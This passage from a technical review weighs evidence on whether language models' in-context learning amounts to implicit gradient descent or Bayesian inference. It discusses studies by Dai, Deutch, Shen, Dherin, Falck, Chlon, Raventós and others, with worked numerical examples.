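The sum on the right is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. Irie and colleagues call this the dual form of the layer. They used it to find which training examples a network relies on for a given prediction.

Dai and colleagues apply the identity in reverse. They remove the softmax from attention and separate the tokens of the examples, $x'_i$, from the tokens of the text that the model has to classify, $x_j$. For an attention query $q$, the output is then

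$$\underbrace{\sum_j W_Vx_j\,(W_Kx_j)^{\top}}_{W_{\text{ZSL}}}\,q+\underbrace{\sum_i W_Vx'_i\,(W_Kx'_i)^{\top}}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}}\,q .$$

They treat $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, the only term left when the prompt has no examples, as the initial weights, and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ as an update to them. The values $W_Vx'_i$ are the meta-gradients because they take the place of the error signals.

The algebra is correct, but it works for any values, so the weight update it describes can make the model fit the examples worse. In the earlier example, with (1, 2), (2, 3) and the query 3, one gradient step improved the fit by changing the weight by 4/3, and the prediction became 4. In the dual form, the values for this step are its error signals, 1/3 and 1/2. If both values are −1 instead, attention outputs −9, as a weight change of −3 would. That change would raise the sum of squared errors on the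 examples from 13 to 106.

An error signal depends on the difference between a prediction and its target. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the value matrix computes that difference. Dai and colleagues do not show that the value matrices of a trained GPT model do anything similar, so their argument would apply equally to an attention layer with random weights. Any fixed update $G$ is a gradient step on some loss, such as $-\operatorname{trace}(G^{\top}W)$, but that loss has no minimum and does not measure how well anything fits the examples.

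The "initial weights" are also unusual because they come from the text that the model has to classify, so they differ for every query. In real attention, the softmax makes all the tokens share a fixed total of attention, so adding examples takes some away from the query's own tokens. This changes the part that the formula treats as fixed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex than their simplified version.

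### How closely in-context learning resembles fine-tuning

The algebra can't settle the matter, so the case depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification datasets. SST2, SST5 and MR are labelled for sentiment, Subj for whether a sentence is subjective, AGNews for the topic of a news story, and CB for whether one statement follows from another.

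They put up to 32 examples in the prompt and compared the result with that of a model fine-tuned on the same examples. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, using each example once, in the order of the prompt. The table gives averages over the six datasets. "Change" means the difference from the original model with no examples in its prompt.

| What they compared | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Baseline |
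|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that in-context learning also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine between the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between the attention scores within the query text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation between the attention given to example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

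All the scores are above their baselines, but most are low for two procedures that are meant to be the same. A cosine of 0.2 means an angle of about 78 degrees, and 90 degrees would mean no similarity.

The high figures in the first row are less impressive given that in-context learning got about 76% of all answers right. On SST2, the smaller model using in-context learning corrected 91.8% of the answers that fine-tuning had corrected, slightly less than its overall accuracy of 92.7%. In-context learning also raised the smaller model's average accuracy more than fine-tuning did, from 55% without examples to 76%, compared with 64% after fine-tuning.

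The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* gives another reason to doubt the comparison with random changes. Random changes usually make a model worse, whereas fine-tuning and in-context learning both improve it. Two changes that improve a model may well resemble each other more than they resemble random changes, even if different mechanisms produce them. The post also objects that Dai and colleagues list similarities that their design guarantees, such as the order of the examples and the restriction to keys and values.

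Another objection in the post is weaker. When a model answers "Berlin" after three examples of countries and their capitals, the answer must already be stored in its weights, and the examples only indicate which question to answer. This is a problem for the idea that the model fits a small regression from scratch. It doesn't count against the strong correspondence, because fine-tuning on the same three examples could also teach a model to respond with a capital, using information already in its weights.

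Dai and colleagues also tried to use their theory to improve attention. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which averages past gradients, so they added a running average of past values to the attention output. They trained two models with 350 million weights each, one with this change and one without. The change raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, the running average gives extra weight to recent tokens, which Dai and colleagues note has helped language models before, so the improvement may have nothing to do with gradient descent.

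### Random vectors and untrained models

Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurements on the smaller model and found a flaw in the measurement for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before calculating the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Suppose the original attention output is $z$, in-context learning adds a random vector $r$, and fine-tuning adds another random vector $r'$. In many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to $z$. Let $r$ and $r'$ each have a squared length of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. By Pythagoras, $z+r$ and $z+r'$ are then twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the first change is

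$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert},$$

and the second is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both now contain $-z$, so their cosine is

$$\frac{(r-z)^{\top}(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert}=\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac14 .$$

Without the scaling, the changes are just $r$ and $r'$, and their cosine is 0.

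The score of 1/4 depends on the length of the random vectors. If they are as long as $z$, the same calculation gives about 0.15, and if they are much longer, the score approaches 1/2. So the published averages of 0.186 and 0.225 are within the range that unrelated changes could produce. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They then ran the same comparison on two untrained models, which cannot learn in context. One had entirely random weights, and the other kept the trained layer normalization and the trained embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and back. The table gives the cosines between changes in attention outputs, without the scaling.

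| Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The fully trained model scored highest only on CB. Deutch and colleagues call this strong evidence against the strong correspondence, but it is better described as removing evidence for it. If a model that cannot learn in context gets the same score, the score is little evidence of how other models learn in context.

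The results for attention scores were more favorable to Dai and colleagues. The original measure compared the attention scores themselves, so two models could look similar because neither had changed much. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead. Average similarity over the five datasets was 0.22 for the trained model, 0.15 for the untrained model and 0.10 for the one with trained embeddings. On SST5, it was 0.31 for the trained model and 0.05 for the untrained one. Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models do at least as well is therefore accurate for attention outputs but not for attention scores.

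### Information from later layers

Fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ in structure. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on the layers above it, because the gradient is computed backward from the loss at the model's output. In a forward pass, the examples can affect a layer's output only through that layer and the ones below it, a property Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. This property rules out an exact match with ordinary fine-tuning unless the lower layers contain a copy of what the upper layers do. Deutch and colleagues cite a 2023 construction in which a transformer trains a smaller transformer within its forward pass, but they know of no sign that real models do this.

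They therefore tried a kind of gradient descent that respects layer causality. It passes each layer's attention output directly to the model's final readout, skipping the remaining layers, and measures the error in the resulting next-token prediction. Each layer then updates its weights using only its own error. The table compares this procedure with ordinary fine-tuning, with results averaged over the six datasets.

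| Similarity to in-context learning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-by-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs, with scaling | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Changes in attention outputs, without scaling | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention scores | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Changes in attention scores | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The layer-by-layer version did better on every measure except the raw attention scores, which penalize any procedure that moves the model far from its starting point. It did clearly better than the untrained models on changes in attention scores, but its advantage on attention outputs was small and inconsistent.

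These results are compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis but do not strongly support it. The similarities are still low. The layer-by-layer version also makes much larger updates, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that this explains part of its advantage.

### Do real weights look like the constructions?

Shen and colleagues also tested the idea of a small hidden model. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the key and query matrices consist almost entirely of zeros. Shen and colleagues calculate that in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, which Meta released in 2023, over 99.99% of the entries in these matrices and about 75% of those in the value matrix would have to be zero. They counted the near-zero weights in LLaMa-7B and found a much lower proportion.

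This shows that LLaMa-7B does not contain the construction in its written form, but it could contain an equivalent one. The zeros depend on the coordinates. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave a linear attention layer computing the same thing with hardly any zeros. A better test would look for properties that rotation does not change, such as whether the product of the key and query matrices maps about half of the directions in the residual stream to zero.

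Shen and colleagues also ask how a model would obtain the factor $\eta/n$, which depends on the number of examples in the prompt. Softmax attention partly answers this because it averages instead of adding, so when the attention scores are small, each of $n$ tokens gets a weight of about $1/n$.

Their third concern is that training never settles on one set of weights. Between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps, the weights of the language model GPT-J kept changing while its ability to learn in context stayed about the same. They conclude that a proof about one choice of weights isn't enough. This conclusion is reasonable, but many different weights can carry out the same algorithm, so the continuing change is not evidence against gradient descent in particular.

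### The order of the examples

Reordering the examples is a more direct test. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect the model's predictions exactly as it affects the algorithm's. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so it gives the same result for every order. Language models, however, are sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight AGNews examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably. They found the same sensitivity in GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

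This rules out exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent but, as Deutch and colleagues point out, not with gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time. Suppose each example changes the weight by 0.2 times its error times its input, starting from zero. If (1, 2) comes before (2, 3), the weight goes to 0.4 and then to 1.28, and the prediction for the query 3 is 3.84. In the opposite order, the weight goes to 1.2 and then to 1.36, and the prediction is 4.08. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their models in this sequential way, so the argument against full-batch descent does not apply to their comparison.

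Shen and colleagues tested two optimizers that can depend on the order of the examples, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found in-context learning far more sensitive to order than either. But they trained for 200 passes through the examples, measured the optimizers' sensitivity every 20 passes, and reported that it declined as training continued. Dai and colleagues trained for only one pass, after which the effect of order may have been much larger, so the two studies did not test the same procedure.

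The amount of variation is also a weak basis for comparison, because it can change with the learning rate. The theorem of Shen and colleagues suggests a stricter test. If swapping two examples raises the probability of "Sports" in the prompted model, the same swap should raise it by the same amount in the fine-tuned one. A fine-tuning procedure could match the prompted model's overall sensitivity to example order and still fail this test for most swaps.

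### Comparing predictions with a fine-tuned model

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMa-7B's predictions after fine-tuning with its predictions with one to eight examples in the prompt. They used AGNews, SST2, CB and RTE, which also tests whether one statement follows from another. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others they changed only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where they guessed a small hidden model might be.

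They measured accuracy and the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens. In-context learning was usually more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster as examples were added. Reordering the examples also changed in-context learning's most probable tokens less than switching to fine-tuning did.

The low overlap is weaker evidence against gradient descent than it seems. Shen and colleagues found that most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes also had little overlap with each other. Low overlap can therefore show only that in-context learning differs from the particular versions of gradient descent they tried, not that it isn't gradient descent.

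The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached an accuracy of 42% on AGNews and 49% on SST2. With 512 examples it reached 69% and 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. If a prompt had the same effect as fine-tuning, the two should need similar numbers of examples. Making 200 passes over eight examples could have caused overfitting, but fine-tuning also did much worse than in-context learning when Dai and colleagues used a single pass.

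The tests for a small hidden model are less conclusive. Shen and colleagues could not try every possible part of the network, and they trained the chosen part to reduce the language model's own error, but a hidden regression would have its own loss. Its weights might also exist only in the activations.

All the language models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier and have about 7 billion weights or fewer. Shen and colleagues found that the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning did not change significantly from GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, to LLaMa-7B. That range is too narrow to predict the results of the same tests on the much larger models of 2026.

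### Context as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that context affects a transformer block exactly as a small change to the weights of its MLP would. The result does not require linear attention, and it seems to revive the idea of implicit fine-tuning.

The proof is short. Let $a(x)$ be the attention output for the query token alone, and $a(C,x)$ the output when the context $C$ is present. The MLP first multiplies this output by a weight matrix $W$. To get the same result without the context, one needs a change $\Delta W$ for which $(W+\Delta W)\,a(x)=W\,a(C,x)$. The smallest such change is

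$$\Delta W=\frac{W\big(a(C,x)-a(x)\big)\,a(x)^{\top}}{\lVert a(x)\rVert^2}.$$

This matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. In one dimension, for example, if the weight is 2 and the context raises the attention output from 3 to 6, their product is 12. Leaving the output at 3 and raising the weight to 4 also gives 12.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, to later blocks, and to the layer normalization used in standard transformers. Real blocks also add their input to their output, so the MLP's final bias has to change along with its weights. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formula on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression and left language models to future work.

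The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, and even if a recurrent network replaces attention. It therefore cannot explain why trained transformers learn in context and untrained ones do not. Dherin and colleagues describe the weight change as a mathematical equivalent that is "never performed on the hardware". They also note that the bias change resembles the vectors that steer a model toward a task, such as function vectors. Because the theorem fits gradient descent and function vectors equally well, it does not help to decide between them.

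The update also depends on the query. If another query's attention output goes from 3 to 4 instead of 6, the weight has to rise from 2 to 2.67 instead of 4. Fine-tuning produces a single set of weights that applies to every query.

Dherin and colleagues then write the updates as gradient descent. Each new context token changes $\Delta W$ slightly, and they express each change as a gradient step on a loss of the form $\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top}W)$. Any update can be written as a gradient step on an artificial loss of this kind. They acknowledge that the gradient form follows from algebra alone, and say the steps are interesting because they measure how much each new token changes the attention output. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, they recover one step of gradient descent on a least-squares loss. That result supports the existence claim, which von Oswald and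 colleagues had already established.

Their experiments offer some evidence beyond the algebra. They took a transformer trained on linear regression and fine-tuned its MLP weights on the examples from a prompt. The fine-tuning and the implicit updates reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This similarity would mean less if an untrained network scored as well, and that comparison undermined the earlier results for attention outputs. The similarity would also have to hold in a language model to support the claim about language models.

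They also looked for a single update that works for many queries. For a one-layer transformer trained on regression, they calculated the update for each of up to 100 queries and found the single matrix that best reproduced them all. With more queries, this matrix worked better on new ones. The same experiment on a language model would be a better test of implicit fine-tuning than the theorem. If one weight change reproduced a prompt's effect on many new queries, and also lowered the model's loss on the examples in that prompt, it would be reasonable to compare it with the change gradient descent makes.

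## Whether language models' predictions follow Bayes' rule

The Bayesian account can be tested on a model's predictions alone, whereas the idea that a prompt fine-tunes the model is about its weights and layers. If a language model treats a list of coin flips as a Bayesian would, its predictions at different points in the list must be related in a certain way, whatever its prior. Which prior the model uses, and whether its training data imply that prior, are separate questions.

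### The martingale property

Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias sees heads, heads, tails. The probability of heads on the next flip is then 0.6. Now suppose the Bayesian makes up that flip, using this probability, and treats it as real. The predicted probability of heads on the flip after it is 4/6 if the made-up flip is heads and 3/6 if it is tails. The average is $0.6\cdot\frac46+0.4\cdot\frac36=0.6$, the same as before. A made-up flip carries no information about the coin, so on average it can't change the prediction.

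Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property. In general, given the items $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the prediction for the next item must equal the prediction for any later one:

$$p(z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

Every exchangeable sequence has the property. By de Finetti's theorem, the exchangeable sequences are those predicted by a Bayesian who treats the items as independent draws from one unknown source. A model without the property therefore can't be that kind of Bayesian, whatever its prior.

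The earlier predictor, which gives 0.9 to whichever side is ahead and 0.5 to each side in a tie, fails the test. After heads, heads, tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.9. If the next, made-up flip is heads, the probability stays at 0.9, and if it is tails, the probability drops to 0.5. The average after the made-up flip is therefore $0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.5=0.86$, which is lower than the original 0.9.

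Falck and colleagues use a drug trial of 100 patients to show why the martingale property matters in practice. Halfway through, the company asks a language model to generate outcomes for the other 50 patients and uses them to decide whether to continue. If the martingale property fails, the forecast for a patient depends on whether the model generates that patient's outcome first or last, even though the order of the patients carries no information.

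### Coin flips, numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of GPT-3, and the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. One experiment used coins with a 30, 50 or 70% chance of a 1. Another used numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The third used short patient records in ordinary language, in which a fever raised the chance of a made-up disease from 30 to 70%. The coin and number prompts gave 20, 50 or 100 items and stated that they were independent and came from the same distribution. The model then continued the list 200 times, adding either half or twice as many items as it had received.

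They calculated three statistics from these runs:

1. The average outcome in the first half of each run minus the average in the second half. The martingale property makes the expected difference zero.
2. How closely a generated outcome is related to the next one, compared with one further on. The two should be equal.
3. How much the runs differ from each other. Each run gives its own estimate of the coin's bias, and the spread of these estimates reflects how uncertain the model is about the coin.

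For the first two, they checked whether the model's value fell within the range that would contain 95% of the values produced by a Bayesian with a very broad prior.

On coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 flips after a prompt of 50, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more common when the models generated 100 flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips after a prompt of 100, their runs drifted steadily toward 1.

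The long runs are weaker evidence than they look. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each item, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 items and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make this point and therefore put more weight on short runs. With that weighting, however, the coin experiment mostly favors the Bayesian account.

The other two experiments give more evidence against the claim that the models are Bayesian. When the models were given 100 numbers drawn around a mean of −1 and generated 50 more, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. The numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of 0.71, which is too low for a Bayesian who believes the stated variance of 1, because uncertainty about the mean can only add to that variance. The models did better when the mean was 0. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell outside the Bayesian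 range.

The third statistic measures how fast uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior who sees equal numbers of heads and tails, the standard deviation of the coin's bias is about 0.10 after 20 flips and 0.055 after 80, so four times the data roughly halves it. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly. GPT-3.5's uncertainty was also too small after few flips and larger than the Bayesian's after more. A strong prior near the true bias could explain only the small early uncertainty, because it should have kept the later uncertainty small too. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

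GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst. They were the only models tested that had been through instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The argument that minimizing log loss leads to the posterior predictive applies to training to predict text, so it is no reason to expect Bayesian predictions after training with a different aim. A defender of that argument therefore has to explain only the failures of GPT-3, Llama 2 and Mistral on the Gaussian numbers.

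### What the violations rule out

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. They also write that a model that violates the martingale property does not follow any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning. This second claim goes too far, because each prediction of a next-token model is exactly the conditional probability of the next token under the joint distribution that the model's predictions define. The experiments test whether that joint distribution treats the items as exchangeable.

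A perfect Bayesian can fail the same test. Suppose someone thinks a sequence is equally likely to come from a fair coin or to strictly alternate, with either side equally likely to come first. After heads, tails, heads, the alternating hypothesis has a probability of 0.8. The next item is then tails with a probability of $0.8\cdot1+0.2\cdot0.5=0.9$, but the one after that is tails with a probability of only $0.8\cdot0+0.2\cdot0.5=0.1$. The martingale property requires these two probabilities to be equal, so it fails badly here.

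Ordinary text contains many lists that alternate, drift or end, so a model trained on it should assign some probability to those patterns. Order also matters in the theory of Xie and colleagues, because of the hidden Markov model.

Falck and colleagues reply that their prompts state that the items are independent and identically distributed, so a model that uses this information should treat them as exchangeable. They also argue that, under Xie and colleagues' assumptions, a Bayesian predictor behaves much like one that treats the examples as independent, and that a predictor that learns efficiently from such examples probably has to recognize that their order doesn't matter.

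These are good reasons to expect the martingale property from a *well-informed* Bayesian. But a model that lacks it could be reasoning badly from the right assumptions or correctly from the wrong ones, and its outputs would be the same in both cases. The reply also creates a problem for defenders of the Bayesian view. If any joint distribution counts, then every next-token model is Bayesian, including an untrained one, and the claim explains nothing. The claim has content only if it specifies the distribution in advance. For a list of coin flips, the natural specification is independent draws from one source, which several of the tested models failed to meet.

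### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) reply to these results in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*. They concede that transformers are not exactly Bayesian on exchangeable data. They attribute this failure to the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each token's position, and propose to measure how much the failure worsens predictions.

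Let $p$ be the Bayesian's probabilities, $q_\pi$ the model's when the examples come in order $\pi$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q_\pi$ over orderings. The expected excess log loss then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\pi)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\log q_\pi(y)\big].$$

The first part is the distance between the model's average prediction across orderings and the Bayesian prediction. The second is the extra loss from using a single ordering, which is never negative. If the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.5 under one ordering and 0.7 under the other, the first part is zero and the second is about 0.03 bits.

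Chlon and colleagues compared averaged predictions with those of a Bayesian who starts from the Jeffreys prior, which adds one half to the count of each outcome. The table gives the distance in bits for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba.

| Examples in the prompt | Two possible outcomes | Four possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
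| 256 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The distances are small, but they favor Bayes only if other predictors do worse. The main alternative, which uses the observed frequencies unchanged, did much worse with four examples and equally well with 256. It is easy to beat after four flips because it often gives one side a probability near zero. Adding one to each count, which is the Bayesian answer for a uniform prior, did about as well as the Jeffreys rule, which adds one half. With three heads in four flips, the Jeffreys rule gives heads a probability of 0.70, adding one gives 0.67, and the raw frequency is 0.75. So the results show that the model smooths its counts sensibly.

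On regression problems written out in digits, the model's predictions were closer to the full Bayesian prediction than to a least-squares one that ignored uncertainty about the line. With one input variable and four examples, they were 0.77 bits from the Bayesian prediction and 1.43 bits from the least-squares one. This is evidence that the model allows for some of the extra uncertainty, although its predictions were still not close to the Bayesian ones.

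Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at every example, so that the numbers no longer showed which example came first. In a Bayesian prediction task, this cut the variation between orderings by a factor of 21 but made predictions slightly worse. Position numbers therefore cause most of the order sensitivity in that task.

They also transferred a small part of the model's activations on one list of outcomes into its processing of another list with different counts. At one layer, this restored 88% of the first list's preference between the possible next outcomes, while random transfers of the same size restored none of it. This is rare causal evidence in this debate from a text-pretrained model. It shows that the model uses a stored summary related to the counts, which a Bayesian would do, but so would anyone who predicts from frequencies. A stricter test would change the count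 by a known amount and check whether the prediction changes as the Bayesian formula requires.

Averaging over orderings still doesn't justify the word "Bayesian" in the title. It never increases expected log loss, but that is true of any predictor. The predictor that gives 0.9 to the more frequent side ignores order, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and it still violates the martingale property. Falck and colleagues also shuffled the observed items before generating each run in their martingale tests, so their statistics were already averages over orderings of the prompt, and they still found violations.

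The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both conclude that language models' predictions on exchangeable data are not exactly Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues add that, on simple counting tasks, this deviation often increases the loss by only a small fraction of a bit per prediction.

### Which prior a transformer uses

Bayesian predictions have the martingale property whatever the prior, so testing for it can't show which prior a model has. Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text and work out what its prior should be. For small transformers trained on regression, the experimenter chooses the tasks and can calculate the Bayesian answer exactly.

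*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers on regression problems that used only a fixed set of weight vectors, or tasks, drawn from a standard Gaussian. The problems had 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and noise with variance 0.25. The main transformer had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences, so with 32,768 tasks, each task appeared about 3,900 times, always with new inputs and noise.

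They compared it with two Bayesians. The first has the training prior and knows that the answer is one of the training vectors $w^{(1)},w^{(2)},\dots$ It predicts with their weighted average,

$$\hat w=\sum_i\pi_iw^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

so vectors that fit the examples better count for more. The second has a Gaussian prior over all possible vectors, and its answer is ridge regression.

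The two methods can give very different predictions, even in one dimension. Suppose the training weights were 1 and 2, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt has the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10) with the query 3. The true weight is 5, so the right answer is 15. The Bayesian predictor that considers only the training weights puts almost all the probability on 2, the weight closer to 5, and predicts 6. Ridge regression predicts $3\cdot\frac{25}{6}=12.5$.

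With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first Bayesian, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks rose, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the first Bayesian's did. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even on vectors halfway between two training vectors, where the first Bayesian still did poorly.

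Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformers more training on the same tasks. This brought them closer to the first Bayesian only below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above the threshold, more training made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the first Bayesian has the lowest possible training loss. Doubling the batch size and doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which didn't change when they trained it four times as long.

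One natural explanation, that the transformer remembers the training vectors only roughly, does not fit the evidence well. To test it, the researchers replaced each vector in the first Bayesian's prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. Rough memory also does not easily explain the effect of dimension. The threshold only about doubled each time the dimension doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

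In the title, "non-Bayesian" is relative to the training prior. Above the threshold, the transformer's predictions are close to those of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution from which the experimenters drew the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't settle whether transformers make Bayesian predictions. It does refute the claim that a transformer with low training loss must predict as a Bayesian with the training prior would. That conclusion follows for a model that reaches the minimum loss, but these transformers end up with predictions that have a slightly higher training loss and work far better on new tasks. Something other than the loss must lead training to those predictions. Penalizing large weights in training lowered the threshold, which suggests that a bias toward simple solutions is partly responsible.

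### A trade between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns this suggestion into a formula. The researchers treat the two Bayesians as two strategies, memorizing and generalizing. Memorizing fits the training data better, but it needs a list of all the tasks and is therefore more complex. On their account, training gradually shifts a network between the two, and its prediction is a weighted average of both. The weight on memorizing is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, with

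$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing strategies on the training tasks, and $K_G$ and $K_M$ are their complexities. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing each strategy's code and data with standard programs and taking the size of the smallest file. The first term grows with training, as evidence for the better-fitting strategy accumulates. The second term acts as a prior against complexity and stays constant.

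Early in training the second term dominates, so a network generalizes. Later the first term can overtake it, and the network starts to memorize. With more tasks, the list is longer and memorizing has a smaller loss advantage, so the switch to memorizing comes later. The formula accounts for both the effect of task diversity and the loss of generalization that Gibson and colleagues observed with Markov chains.

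The researchers fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs, and then predicted the networks' outputs across training lengths and numbers of tasks. They repeated this for 72 combinations of network width, context length and task dimension. In linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the outputs on average. In a classification task, its predictions matched the network's 92% of the time. In a task of guessing the mix of colored balls in an urn, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the network's outputs was 0.97.

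Part of this success is unsurprising, because a mixture of two predictors that already resemble the network will fit it well. Predicting when the network changes from one predictor to the other is harder, but the formula also did this well. It implied that the time before memorizing takes over should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. The urn experiments confirmed this, although the last two changes came later than predicted. The formula also fitted wider networks, which memorized more, when its penalty on complexity was smaller.

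The paper disputes the claim of Raventós and colleagues that above the threshold more training only makes a network generalize better. In the urn task, networks trained on many tasks still moved slowly toward memorizing them. The two findings come from different settings and may both be right. If the time to memorize grows very fast with the number of tasks, then above some number memorizing takes longer than any practical training run, and the network only gets better at ridge regression during that run.

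The researchers say that whether in-context learning is Bayesian "depends on the assumptions". A network that generalizes is not Bayesian if one considers only the training tasks, but it is if one includes a prior against complex strategies. This is better than choosing a prior afterwards to fit the results, because the same formula must also predict the behavior of networks that weren't used to fit it.

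The assumptions concern training, though, so the formula's weight on memorizing depends on how the network was trained and is the same for every prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure which of the two priors is right would revise that weight as examples arrive. In the one-dimensional case, the two answers are 6 and 12.5, and weighting them equally gives 9.25. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two priors would find the examples over 100,000 times more probable under the Gaussian one and answer 12.5. The researchers fitted the formula to sequences from the training tasks and left prompts with new tasks, where a fixed weight and a revised one would differ most, to future work.

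### Belief, examples and steering

A related formula describes large language models. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how models take on a persona. They asked models whether they would say statements typical of psychopathy, narcissism and three other outlooks. The prompt included up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer. The vector was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer.

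They interpret the probability of an answer that fits the persona as the model's belief in that persona. If $o$ is the odds in its favor, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the strength of steering, then

$$\log o=am+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

On this reading, $b$ is the prior, the examples add evidence, and steering changes the prior. With the made-up values $a=2$, $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the model gives the persona's answer 2% of the time without examples and 50% of the time after 16 examples. Steering with $m=1$ lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50% to 4, and steering with $m=-1$ raises it to 36.

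With its four fitted numbers, the formula closely matched Llama-3.1-8B's behavior. Over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fitting. It was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. When the prompt instead taught Llama-3.1-8B to use swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news, the correlation was 0.96. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which a persona takes over.

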